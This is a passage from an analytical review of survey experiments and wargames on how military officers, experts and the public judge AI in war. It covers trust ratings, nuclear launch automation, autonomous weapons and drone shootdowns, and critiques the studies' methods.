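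Average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The officers evidently wanted some regulation, but the ratings give little reason to think it had to be international. Lushenko also reports that congressional authorization raised trust by 0.14, but this figure is a correlation. Authorization was not one of the nine randomly varied features, and he asked officers for their views on it after they had rated the systems. The result is significant only at his lenient threshold of 10 percent.

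### From the battlefield to the war room

Throughout the 2026 article, Lushenko presents these ratings as evidence about strategic-level decision-making, in which leaders debate whether and how to use force. But the vignette the officers read described Army forces with a new technology in a war already under way. No leader in it received a recommendation from an AI, and nobody had to choose between war and peace. In the earlier Modern War Institute article, he presented the same survey as evidence about trust in machines on the battlefield.

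He replies that officers' attitudes toward AI probably carry over from tactics to campaign planning and strategy. Senior officers are responsible for turning battlefield operations into strategic results, so they may judge AI by the same considerations at every level. He writes that researchers who disagree can add explicitly strategic scenarios to his survey.

The reply is plausible for broad attitudes, since an officer who dislikes unsupervised machines in a strike will probably dislike them in war planning too. But several of the features have no clear equivalent in war planning. For a strike system, precision means misidentifying few targets. Advice to blockade a port or wait another week has no comparable error rate, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The vignette also told officers how many civilians were harmed, whereas a president has only a forecast, which may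 come from the AI giving the advice.

Lushenko's argument is further weakened by earlier research he cites, including his own, in which servicemembers distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. If they do, their rating of one is poor evidence of how they would rate the other. Testing his claim would require the strategic scenarios he leaves to his critics. Until someone runs that test, the survey supports conclusions about weapons and support systems in a conventional war, and it is a hypothesis that they extend to strategic advice.

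He also concedes that the survey does not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. Officers write requirements for new systems in calm conditions, so the survey is reasonable evidence of what they would ask for, but it is weaker evidence of what they would accept during a reported missile attack.

It is also unclear whether the officers were rating trust in Lushenko's sense. He defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and distinguishes it from judgments about legitimacy. But civilian casualties had the largest effect on the officers' ratings, and a weapon can perform as expected and still harm hundreds of civilians. The effect of regulation is also ambiguous, because rules may make a system more predictable or only more acceptable. The ratings may partly reflect whether the officers approved of what the machine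 had done.

### The public, cadets and British officers

Kreps, George, Lushenko and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, found that the American public's willingness to see AI used exceeded their trust in it. They asked about several fields, including armed drones, surgery and police surveillance, and the gap was especially clear for police surveillance. The reasons they found in a second experiment included a fear of missing out and a hope that later versions would deserve more trust.

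Lushenko took the precision and autonomy scales in his officer survey from this work, but he asked the officers only about trust. This is unfortunate because he suspects that they have a trust paradox of their own. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, he said that military culture had led senior officers to support capabilities they do not trust. If he is right, a low trust rating does not predict that an officer will oppose a system or refuse to use it.

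Officers and civilians seem to agree on some of what makes AI acceptable. According to Lushenko's summary, Kreps and colleagues found that greater accuracy and less machine control increased public support, as they increased officers' trust. Regulation mattered to officers but not to the public. This difference fits the officers' position, since they could face an inquiry when a machine kills the wrong people.

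In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed the most to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, starts from the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI.

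Lushenko attributes the gap to generational differences. But cadets are younger than war college students and have never commanded troops or answered for a mistaken strike, so comparing the two groups cannot separate age from experience. If experience is the cause, today's cadets will grow more demanding as they rise through the ranks, whereas a generational difference would gradually fill the armed forces with officers who tolerate more error. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following the same people over time. Repeated surveys of successive classes would also help. Turunen and Keinonen, for example, surveyed the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 about the ethical acceptability of AI in war.

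Sparrow warned in the podcast against simply deferring to people who grew up with digital technology. Through familiarity, they may learn that old fears were exaggerated, or they may stop noticing real problems. Cadets' statements about accuracy may also be a poor guide to their behavior. In the aircraft task, West Point's cadets followed a barely tested adviser less often than a well-tested one, although they were different cadets answering a different kind of question.

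In the same conversation, Lushenko claimed that cadets can be trained to accept "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs human soldiers. Supporting that claim would require measuring cadets' acceptance before and after training, preferably with an untrained comparison group, because a single round of ratings shows only what cadets already think.

The British evidence bears most directly on whether attitudes hold across levels of war. Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior officers at the United Kingdom's Joint Services Command and Staff College and found that they considered largely the same factors as the Americans when judging AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. This supports his position better than the vignette does, because it covers all three levels. But officers can consider the same factors at every level and weigh them differently. An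 officer might accept full autonomy in a ship's missile defences, where seconds count, and reject it in a plan for ending the war, while citing speed and human control in both cases.

### Security professionals and nuclear weapons

Opinion about nuclear weapons is much less conditional. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Ninety-six percent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and issue launch orders.

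Support for other limits was weaker. Seventy percent favoured a ban on autonomous military action, 67 percent on autonomous cyber operations, and 65 percent on letting AI escalate an operation by itself. Only 56 percent favoured a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization. The first and last figures are hard to reconcile, because killing someone without authorization seems to be a clear case of autonomous military action. Respondents may have been thinking of exceptions such as missile defence, or reacting to the wording or to the order of the options, which IST did not randomize.

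The sample is more senior than most in this field, but also more self-selected. IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). It sent 350 invitations between April and July 2026 and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the 111 people who finished, 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included former assistant secretaries and retired generals, and more than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue, and that the results probably do not apply outside the United States.

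The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported the survey and partnered with IST on the project. FLI campaigns on the dangers of AI, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent systems until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. Its involvement is a reason for caution with the survey's more contested findings, such as the estimates of catastrophic risk, which may depend heavily on who agreed to take part. It doesn't show that the answers are slanted, and IST states that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

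Selection probably matters less for the 96 percent figure, because a more ordinary sample of officials would probably also have endorsed the principle that humans make launch decisions by a large margin. That principle is already American policy, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language in July 2026 that would bar AI from making those decisions. The exact percentages are less certain. IST calculated each one from the people who answered that question, and it asked only respondents with relevant expertise its detailed nuclear questions, so a figure on this subject may rest on far fewer than 111 answers.

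The bigger problem is that both nuclear questions leave out decision aids. A president who orders a launch because an AI has reported incoming missiles has still made the decision, so the 96 percent could be satisfied with an arrangement that invites automation bias. In their foreword to the report, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, note that policy keeps AI out of launch decisions while the armed forces build more of it into the sensing, warning and decision support around them. IST's respondents did rank the acceleration of decisions beyond human command as the top military risk from AI, which suggests that many of them know a human decision can become a formality. Experiments on nuclear automation test this problem more directly because they put respondents into a crisis.

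### From ratings to behaviour

Surveys like these are good at finding the conditions people attach to a technology before they have to use it, which helps those who buy or design military systems. One war college student wanted accuracy above 95 percent from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Engineers can test a system against that standard and expect objections if it falls short. According to the conjoint results, even a highly accurate system may lose officers' confidence if it harms many civilians or operates without rules.

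Ratings cannot show whether respondents' reliance on AI matches how reliable it is, because neither survey gave them advice to follow or a right answer to find. The officers' trust rose with precision, as it should, but no one can say how much trust a system of "maximum precision" deserves on a five-point scale. Henschke made a related point in the podcast when he distinguished whether people trust something from whether it deserves their trust. Lushenko goes too far when he writes that his results contradict the claim that servicemembers defer uncritically to machines, because an officer can express well-reasoned reservations about AI in a questionnaire and still accept all its recommendations when time is short.

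Officers' stated trust could understate or overstate how much they rely on a system. An officer who distrusts a system may have to use it because a superior orders it, and may then check its output with unusual care or give up checking because there is too much of it. Another who gave it the top rating may overrule it the first time it contradicts what he sees. To find out which pattern is common, researchers would need to measure stated trust and behavior in the same people, for example by collecting officers' ratings some weeks before giving them an identification task. The least trusting officers are showing algorithm aversion if they reject good and bad advice alike, but sound judgment if they reject mainly the bad advice.

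## Scenario surveys on the use of force

In a scenario survey, respondents consider a crisis in which a rival has acted and some of the facts are in doubt, and they say whether the country should strike, retaliate or hold back. This is closer to making a decision than rating a system from 1 to 5, which doesn't commit an officer to any course of action. The researchers vary the role AI plays in the crisis.

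Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. In one, AI analysed intelligence for the American side. In the other, a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed American troops. Each experiment compared AI with people in the same role. AI raised willingness to use force in one experiment and lowered it in the other.

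### Intelligence from one's own AI

The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. They may simply have given the AI's conclusions less weight, which makes people slower to act on a warning but could make them quicker to act when a report is reassuring. The result therefore does not show that AI analysis makes war less likely.

Suppose an adviser puts the chance that a rival is about to attack at 40 percent and favours a strike only above 60 percent. She believes that human analysts are right in 80 percent of cases and an AI in 65 percent. A warning from the analysts raises her estimate to 73 percent, so she recommends a strike. The same warning from the AI raises it to only 55 percent, so she waits. Now suppose she instead receives a report that the rival's troops are on a routine exercise. It would lower her estimate to 14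 percent if it came from the analysts, but only to 26 percent if it came from the AI. A more nervous adviser, who would strike at anything above 20 percent, would stand down if the report came from the analysts but still favour a strike if it came from the AI. An experiment in which the AI's reports are sometimes reassuring could show whether experts become more cautious about using force when the information comes from an AI, or only trust the information less.

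Nobody can say whether the discount is algorithm aversion, because the AI in an invented crisis has no real accuracy.

People may discount a machine's advice more heavily when the stakes are higher, which could explain why the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* discounted it and West Point's cadets did not. Perhaps people will accept what a machine reports about the shape of a tail but want a person to be accountable for a claim that could start a war. These studies can't establish this because their samples and tasks differ so much. A direct test would keep the advice the same and vary the stakes.

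*AI nuclear integration*, a survey experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined over-reliance on AI decision aids in nuclear early warning. According to its title, it found evidence of automation bias, which seems to contradict the experts' caution. The post is unreviewed, so it is weaker evidence than a journal article based on specialists' responses. Both findings could still be right, because an officer may believe a machine's warning too readily and yet be reluctant to act on it.

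### Accidents caused by a rival's AI

In scenarios where a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, the experts considered the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only human operators were involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that national security practitioners are less forgiving of a machine's mistake than of a similar one by a person. The result is evidence against the idea that governments could blame a malfunction and let an incident pass.

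The experts could have had several reasons. Most officers can imagine making a tired radar operator's mistake. With a faulty AI weapon, the experts may have blamed the government that chose to deploy it, perhaps months earlier and under no pressure. Some may also have doubted that the killing was an accident, which would fit Jervis's argument that people see too much intention in what others do. Others may have expected it to happen again, because every copy of the weapon runs the same software.

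A rival hoping to avoid retaliation would need to know why the Americans wanted to retaliate. Withdrawing the weapon would help if they feared another accident, but not if they suspected a deliberate attack. In that case, the rival might have to hand over the system's records. Researchers could add each gesture to the vignette at random and see which reduces the demand for retaliation.

"Deserving of retaliation" is also a moral judgment, and an official can think that a rival deserves punishment but still advise the president to hold back. In the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, a short summary of the experiments, Lin-Greenberg concludes more modestly that AI can alter how decision-makers perceive a rival. He notes that theories of interstate behaviour often depend on such perceptions. Team games on drones and rival AI go beyond perceptions, because the players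 have to agree on a response.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A rival's AI can also affect a crisis before it harms anyone. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine will carry it out.

Their argument starts from a weakness in nuclear threats. Suppose a state seizes territory and threatens nuclear war against anyone who tries to take it back. If the victim's allies also have nuclear weapons, carrying out the threat would be suicidal. If the allies attack anyway, the state's rational choice is to give up the territory, and the allies can work this out in advance. Scholars who doubt that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence rely heavily on this reasoning.

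Handing the launch decision to a machine removes the leader's last chance to reconsider. A computer doesn't take the consequences of retaliation into account unless someone has programmed it to. Political scientists call giving up the choice in this way tying one's hands. They compare it to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the other driver sees this happen, he can avoid a collision only by swerving himself.

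The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is a partial precedent for the system Schwartz and Horowitz tested. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found that communications with the leadership were cut, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack and left the final decision to a person, whereas theirs was fully automated and protected a conquest.

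The vignette is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and the automated version adds that the system has been switched on. A third version, used in the first study, contained a vaguer, implicit threat, which was less credible and less effective than the explicit ones.

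Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join NATO in attacking, and the threat counts as more effective the less they supported this. Another question asked about the risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO held back. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of British citizens and one of members of Parliament (MPs):

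| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | +12.3 points | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for attacking | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | −9 points |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

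### How citizens and MPs responded

In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed attacking when a machine controlled the launch, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin did. Total support for attacking changed less, staying between 42 and 47 percent in the two versions, so automation seems mainly to have strengthened opposition among people who would not have supported an attack anyway. Even in the automated version, a large minority would defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty obligation to defend Estonia and to some respondents' belief that Russia was bluffing.

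The first study used strong wording. The automated version said that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which ruled out a human override, while the other version stressed that Putin himself would decide. The second study removed both sentences. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for attacking was no longer statistically significant. That effect may still exist, because the estimate was in the same direction and could have missed significance by chance.

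The MPs responded differently. Their support for attacking was about nine points lower when the launch was automated, a net difference of ten or eleven MPs. Each MP saw both versions, in random order, so that a small sample could yield a more precise comparison. The reported significance level (p ≈ .02) implies a plausible range of roughly 1 to 17 points for the difference. The survey asked the MPs about three outcomes, and a strict correction for testing all three would leave the result on attacking just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

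Yet the MPs did not find the automated threat more credible, even though it changed the policy they supported. Only the first public sample fits the full theory, which predicts that automation makes a threat more credible and that people back down because they believe it. The second sample found the automated threat more credible but showed no clear change in policy. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that their evidence is "somewhat inconsistent", but argue that each study gives some support to the idea that automation helps the state making the threat.

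Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. One is that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, which was new and could not be bargained with, and so backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. But someone who simply weighs outcomes by their probability would treat an estimate of 39 percent the same way however sure of it they were. The explanation therefore works only if the MPs disliked unknown odds in themselves, as many people do. Researchers could test it by asking MPs for a range instead of a single number.

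The other explanation is political: an MP who backs down might find it easier to defend the decision to voters by pointing to an unprecedented doomsday machine. Automation would then give the opposing government an excuse to retreat, even if nobody thought the threat had become more likely to be carried out.

Showing each MP both versions could have influenced the answers, but it doesn't easily explain this pattern. MPs who guessed the purpose of the study and wanted to help would probably have lowered their support for an attack and raised their estimates of nuclear use. MPs who wanted to appear consistent would have kept both answers the same across the two versions.

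### Whether backing down would reduce the danger

The public's fear of accidents creates a problem for the theory, because a machine could fire by mistake even if people give way to the threat. Giving way protects them only from the launch that an attack would have provoked. This weakens Schwartz and Horowitz's suggestion that the fear could help the state making the threat by making its opponent more willing to give way.

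A hypothetical citizen believes that with Putin in control, the chance of nuclear use is 40 percent if NATO attacks and 20 percent if it doesn't, so attacking adds 20 points of risk. If automation raises both figures by the amounts in the first study, they become about 52 and 33 percent, and attacking adds 19 points. The citizen then thinks nuclear use is more likely whatever NATO does, but has no stronger reason to oppose an attack.

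This reasoning is weaker if NATO's retreat would end the crisis and Russia would then switch the system off, because the risk of an accident would last only days. It is also likely that few respondents subtracted one risk from the other. Still, the reasoning may help explain why a large increase in credibility came with a small and inconsistent fall in support for attacking. It also implies that an automated threat coerces best when the machine is known to be reliable. Experimenters could test this by varying the system's record of false alarms.

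Besides changing who controls the launch, the automated version of the vignette added a second public announcement by Putin and had Russia activate a system. The trigger may also have been more sensitive, because the machine would respond to any detected missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft, while the general threat concerned their use against Russian forces in Estonia. These differences could account for some of the 12.3 points. A fairer comparison would use the same trigger in both versions and, in the version without automation, have Putin make a second announcement and put his forces on alert.

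In the vignette, intelligence agencies confirm the system, which also settles what might be the hardest question in a real crisis: whether the other side's software has an override. A government can't observe this as easily as it can watch missiles being moved. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate the system, stake its reputation on public statements, send private warnings, or deliberately leave the matter ambiguous. They leave the effect of doubts about the system to future research.

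In the public samples, automation did not significantly increase the sense of threat from Russia, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, although Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that it would increase all three. This does not show that automation would have few drawbacks for the threatening state. Any nuclear threat already alarmed respondents, so they had little room to become more alarmed. The survey also left out drawbacks that the public cannot judge in a few minutes, such as the risk to Russia itself from a system its leader can't stop.

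AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* challenges the premise, arguing that no government is likely to give machines control of nuclear launch. It cites obstacles including the shortage of training data and the difficulty of making AI robust against enemy deception. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect leaders to be reluctant to give up control, and oppose adopting such systems. Their experiment concerns how a target would react to an automated threat, so its findings could hold even if the scenario is improbable. The findings matter more if states can gain from the mere suspicion that they have automated their forces.

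### Public attitudes to autonomous weapons

Most people asked about autonomous weapons in the abstract want a human in charge. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults, in which 79 percent said a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was 81 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. The poll took place during a public dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, which may have strengthened opinions. The question also mentioned no drawbacks to requiring a human decision, which makes the principle easier to support.

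Schwartz and Horowitz describe baseline opposition to lethal autonomous weapons as high but malleable, citing Horowitz's 2016 article *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* for its malleability. In a more recent Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, support for such weapons rose when the question supposed that rivals were building them, with strong support rising 13 points to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The same people appear to have answered both questions, so some may have taken the mention of rivals as a hint to reconsider. An experiment would put each question to a separate group.

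Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, political scientists linked to the Peace Research Center Prague, have used experiments to study why people oppose autonomous weapons. Their *Algorithmic Aversion?*, published online in 2023, tested three possible concerns among Americans: that the weapons cause accidents, that nobody can be held responsible when they do, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. The risk of error mattered most. According to the center's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, opinion quickly turned in favour of the machine when it was less likely than a human-operated weapon to misidentify its target. Mentioning command responsibility or the indignity of automated killing had only limited effects.

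This result is consistent with 79 percent insisting on human control. They chose between a human and a machine without being told anything about mistakes, whereas in the experiment the human would have hit the wrong target more often. Many people may prefer a human decision when the error rates are equal but give up that preference to spare civilians.

The finding depends on respondents accepting the error rate they read. In an actual war, the armed forces that want to use a weapon are often the ones reporting its accuracy, and the enemy will dispute their figures. The experiment shows that people would accept an autonomous weapon they believed to be more accurate than a human, but it doesn't show what would convince them that it was. The weak effect of responsibility may also be partly due to the wording, since a statement that a commander will answer for mistakes reassures only people who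 believe it.

Most earlier experiments were also limited because they surveyed Americans and often made the targets terrorists, whom respondents may be unusually willing to see killed. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann therefore ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the risk of misidentifying targets affected support for autonomous weapons in all four countries, while the type of enemy did not. The second result suggests that the terrorist scenarios did not distort the earlier findings much. Support was highest in China, but this is harder to interpret because some respondents may hesitate to criticize a weapon their government might be developing.

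### Who gets the blame

Error also affects blame, though studies differ in whom they ask people to blame. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), from the University of Essex, describes an experiment led by Rael Dawtry. People blamed a robot more for the same civilian deaths when the description made it sound more advanced, so the extra blame came from what they assumed about the robot's ability to choose.

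In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) used three survey experiments on a representative American sample to measure how much the public blames drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. They varied how much the human and the machine shared control. An earlier study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, summarized in the Peace Research Center Prague's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, covered blame for civilian deaths, approval of the strike and judgments of whether it was ethical.

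The important question in a crisis is whether blaming a machine reduces the blame on the people behind it. If a government's drone sank a foreign patrol boat, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's accident experiment suggests that experts in the victim's country would become more inclined to retaliate, and the state would bear that retaliation. This fits the Essex result if people treat an advanced machine as an agent of the government that built it. But the Essex study concerns civilian deaths and the accident experiment concerns the respondents' own soldiers, so the two may be measuring different reactions. Asking the same respondents about the robot, its operator, its commander and its government would show whether blame shifts among them or increases overall.

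### Striking to stop an AI breakthrough

In another kind of scenario, the danger is an AI that a rival has not yet used. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small survey posted on the forum LessWrong, asked whether respondents would order a military strike on China to stop an AI breakthrough. In the vignette, a Chinese system has begun rapidly improving itself, and China intends to give it comprehensive control, including over military capabilities, within days or weeks. China appears to be hiding its position and stalling. The respondent's security team unanimously recommends an immediate strike with all available capabilities.

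The scenario fits one of Fearon's reasons for war, which is that a state may expect its rival to break a settlement later. This danger is greatest when the rival is about to become much stronger. If China will soon control an overwhelming technology, it may not keep next month a promise it makes today. A government that would never otherwise start a war might then see a reason to attack before China has the technology. The vignette adds secrecy, which makes it hard to find out how strong the rival already is.

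But the wording pushes respondents hard towards attacking. The advisers all agree, they call the situation a plausible existential threat, and no further reliable intelligence can arrive before the decision. The vignette offers no option between striking and not striking, such as an ultimatum, sabotage or a proposal for joint inspections. Researchers also can't tell from the answers why respondents chose as they did. Respondents may say yes because they fear self-improving AI or just because they are reluctant to overrule every adviser, and they may say no because they doubt the breakthrough or because they refuse to attack a nuclear-armed country with everything available.

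A more informative survey would randomly vary the details of the scenario. One group could read about an AI breakthrough and another about a new missile defence that would shift the balance of power by the same amount, to test whether people fear AI in particular. The survey could also vary whether the advisers agree, how certain the intelligence is, and the type of strike, from a cyberattack on a data centre to a full-scale attack. A forum survey with one alarming vignette can help in designing that experiment, but it is a poor guide to what the public would support and a worse one to what a president would do.

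### Why AI raises willingness to use force in some scenarios and lowers it in others

The main experiments differ in what the AI does and in what respondents compare it with:

| Study | Role of the AI | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | Analyses intelligence for one's own side | Human analysts | Less willingness to take military action |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | Operates in a rival's weapon that accidentally kills one's troops | Human operators | Retaliation seems more deserved |
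| Schwartz and Horowitz | Will launch a nuclear weapon if attacked | A launch decision by Putin | Less support for attacking among MPs and in the first public sample, no clear change in the second |
| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | Operates a weapon with fewer errors | A human-operated weapon | More support for using the AI weapon |

Distrust of AI could produce the first three effects. Someone who distrusts a machine will hesitate to act on its warnings and will resent the government whose machine kills people. The same person may prefer not to provoke a machine that controls nuclear weapons. The last experiment shows that this distrust mostly fades when people learn that the machine makes fewer mistakes. Unlike the other three, that experiment asked people to choose between weapons, so it can't show whether people with a more accurate weapon would go to war more readily.

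The two experiments on a rival's AI seem to conflict most, and the timing of the harm may explain much of the difference. In the accident scenario, the machine has already killed, and the published summary gives no sign that retaliation would make it kill again. In the Estonian scenario, it has killed nobody, but an attack would make it fire. Anger at a rival's AI can therefore lead to retaliation in the first case, and fear of it to restraint in the second. The stakes and samples also differ. The accident scenario involves the deaths of some soldiers and was given to American specialists, while the Estonian one involves a possible nuclear strike on British or other European targets and was given to British citizens and legislators.

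Researchers could separate these explanations by combining the two vignettes. Every respondent would read that a rival's AI weapon has accidentally killed their country's troops. Half would be told that the system will respond automatically to any counterattack, and the other half that the rival's president would have to approve a response. If fear of triggering an automatic response produces restraint, the first group should be less willing to retaliate, even though both groups have the same reason to be angry.

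## Simulations and wargames with randomly assigned AI conditions

In a vignette experiment, respondents get a fixed set of facts about one moment in a crisis, answer once and never learn what happens next. In a simulation or wargame, the crisis continues. The rival moves again, players may ask for more intelligence before they commit, and many games require a team to agree on one recommendation.

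In simulations and wargames, researchers can record players' requests for intelligence, which are evidence of hesitation, and several rounds of play can reveal an effect that appears only after the shooting starts. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) distinguishes outcome data, which are the players' decisions, from deliberative data, which are the arguments that led to those decisions. An article in War on the Rocks argues that players' reasoning matters as well as their decisions, particularly when a game is played only once or twice, and treats the debriefing as essential because players explain their reasoning there.

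Governments have learned from such games without any comparison group. The 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it shocked the players and helped turn US policy against the belief that leaders could keep a nuclear exchange limited. But a single game can't show which feature of its scenario caused a bad outcome, because that requires a randomized comparison.

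Wargame results are noisy. Each team yields only one decision, which a forceful colonel may determine. Facilitators may run rooms differently, note-takers choose what to record, and umpires can steer a game towards the outcome they expect. Experienced players are also hard to recruit. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares experts with language models in a US–China crisis, used more than a hundred, but many games have a few dozen. A review in War on the Rocks reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames it covered had not adequately quantified statistical significance or accounted for errors and biases.

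### Retaliation for a drone and for a crewed aircraft

The forerunner of the AI games concerned remotely piloted drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases suggest that states retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

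Lin-Greenberg therefore ran the comparison as a wargame, randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams of three to five. Each team played a US military planning cell at a regional air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia fires a surface-to-air missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over Dakastan, a US ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Only the type of aircraft and the loss of its crew differed between teams. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died.

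The games were one-sided. Teams responded to a script instead of a live opponent, so the researcher did not have to judge who had won an exchange. He also assigned players to both versions at the same time so that outside events would affect both alike. Earlier wargames that varied conditions had usually done so between rounds or between games held on different dates, so the news or the players' fatigue could explain the difference.

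| What the teams recommended or discussed | Four drone teams | Three crewed-aircraft teams |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to recover remains or wreckage | 1 ("if easy") | 2 |
| Wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worry about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed condition only 1 time in 35. The split is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though seven teams are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

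All four drone teams responded to the attack. One moved future flights further from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed fighter escorts, a condemnation at the United Nations and a threat of sanctions. A third recommended a formal protest, a higher alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth recommended a show of force near the contested region. Players on the drone teams also joked about the loss, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill for the Predator, whereas an Army colonel on a crewed-aircraft team said that the gloves were off.

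Lin-Greenberg had expected milder responses to the loss of a drone because it gives planners less reason to weaken the enemy's forces and makes them less angry. The teams' discussions were consistent with both reasons, although he found more talk of preventing future attacks than of revenge. Fears of looking weak and of a wider war were common in both conditions. The drone teams weighed the same dangers but decided that losing a Predator did not justify the risk.

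In one of the crewed-aircraft teams, an Air Force aviator wanted to destroy the SA-8 missile site that had fired. A cyber operations officer thought it too early to drop weapons and preferred to position forces first, while an Army officer considered one site too little and proposed hitting a whole company of them or the command post. The team settled on striking a single site from friendly airspace. A questionnaire given to the same people would have produced an average somewhere between waiting and a large strike, and would have missed both the team's decision and the fact that the one player who consistently argued for delay was overruled.

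However, the crewed aircraft in these games cost about four times as much as the drone, and four Americans had died, so the two losses differed in more than one respect. Lin-Greenberg separated some of these differences in a survey experiment with 158 US military officers, who chose among no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force and a limited airstrike. He varied whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, fell into enemy hands or was rescued. Officers favoured a stronger response than they did for a drone in all three cases, even when the pilot was rescued and only the aircraft was lost, as with a drone. They may have been responding to the attempt to kill someone.

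### Fewer escalations per incident, but more incidents

Restraint after one incident doesn't make drones safe overall. A rival who expects no retaliation has less reason to hold fire, and Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more prone to shoot at a drone. The government that owns the drones may also send them where it would not send a pilot. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, calls this a moral hazard. In his book of the same title, on which the talk was based, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to escalate.

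Whether replacing crewed aircraft with drones reduces escalation depends on both the number of shootdowns and the chance that each one escalates. If crewed flights led to ten shootdowns in a decade and one in five escalated, there would be two escalations. If drones cut that chance to one in twenty but raised the number of shootdowns to 30, the expected total would fall to 1.5. At 50 shootdowns, it would rise to 2.5. The main wargames provide evidence only on the chance that a shootdown escalates.

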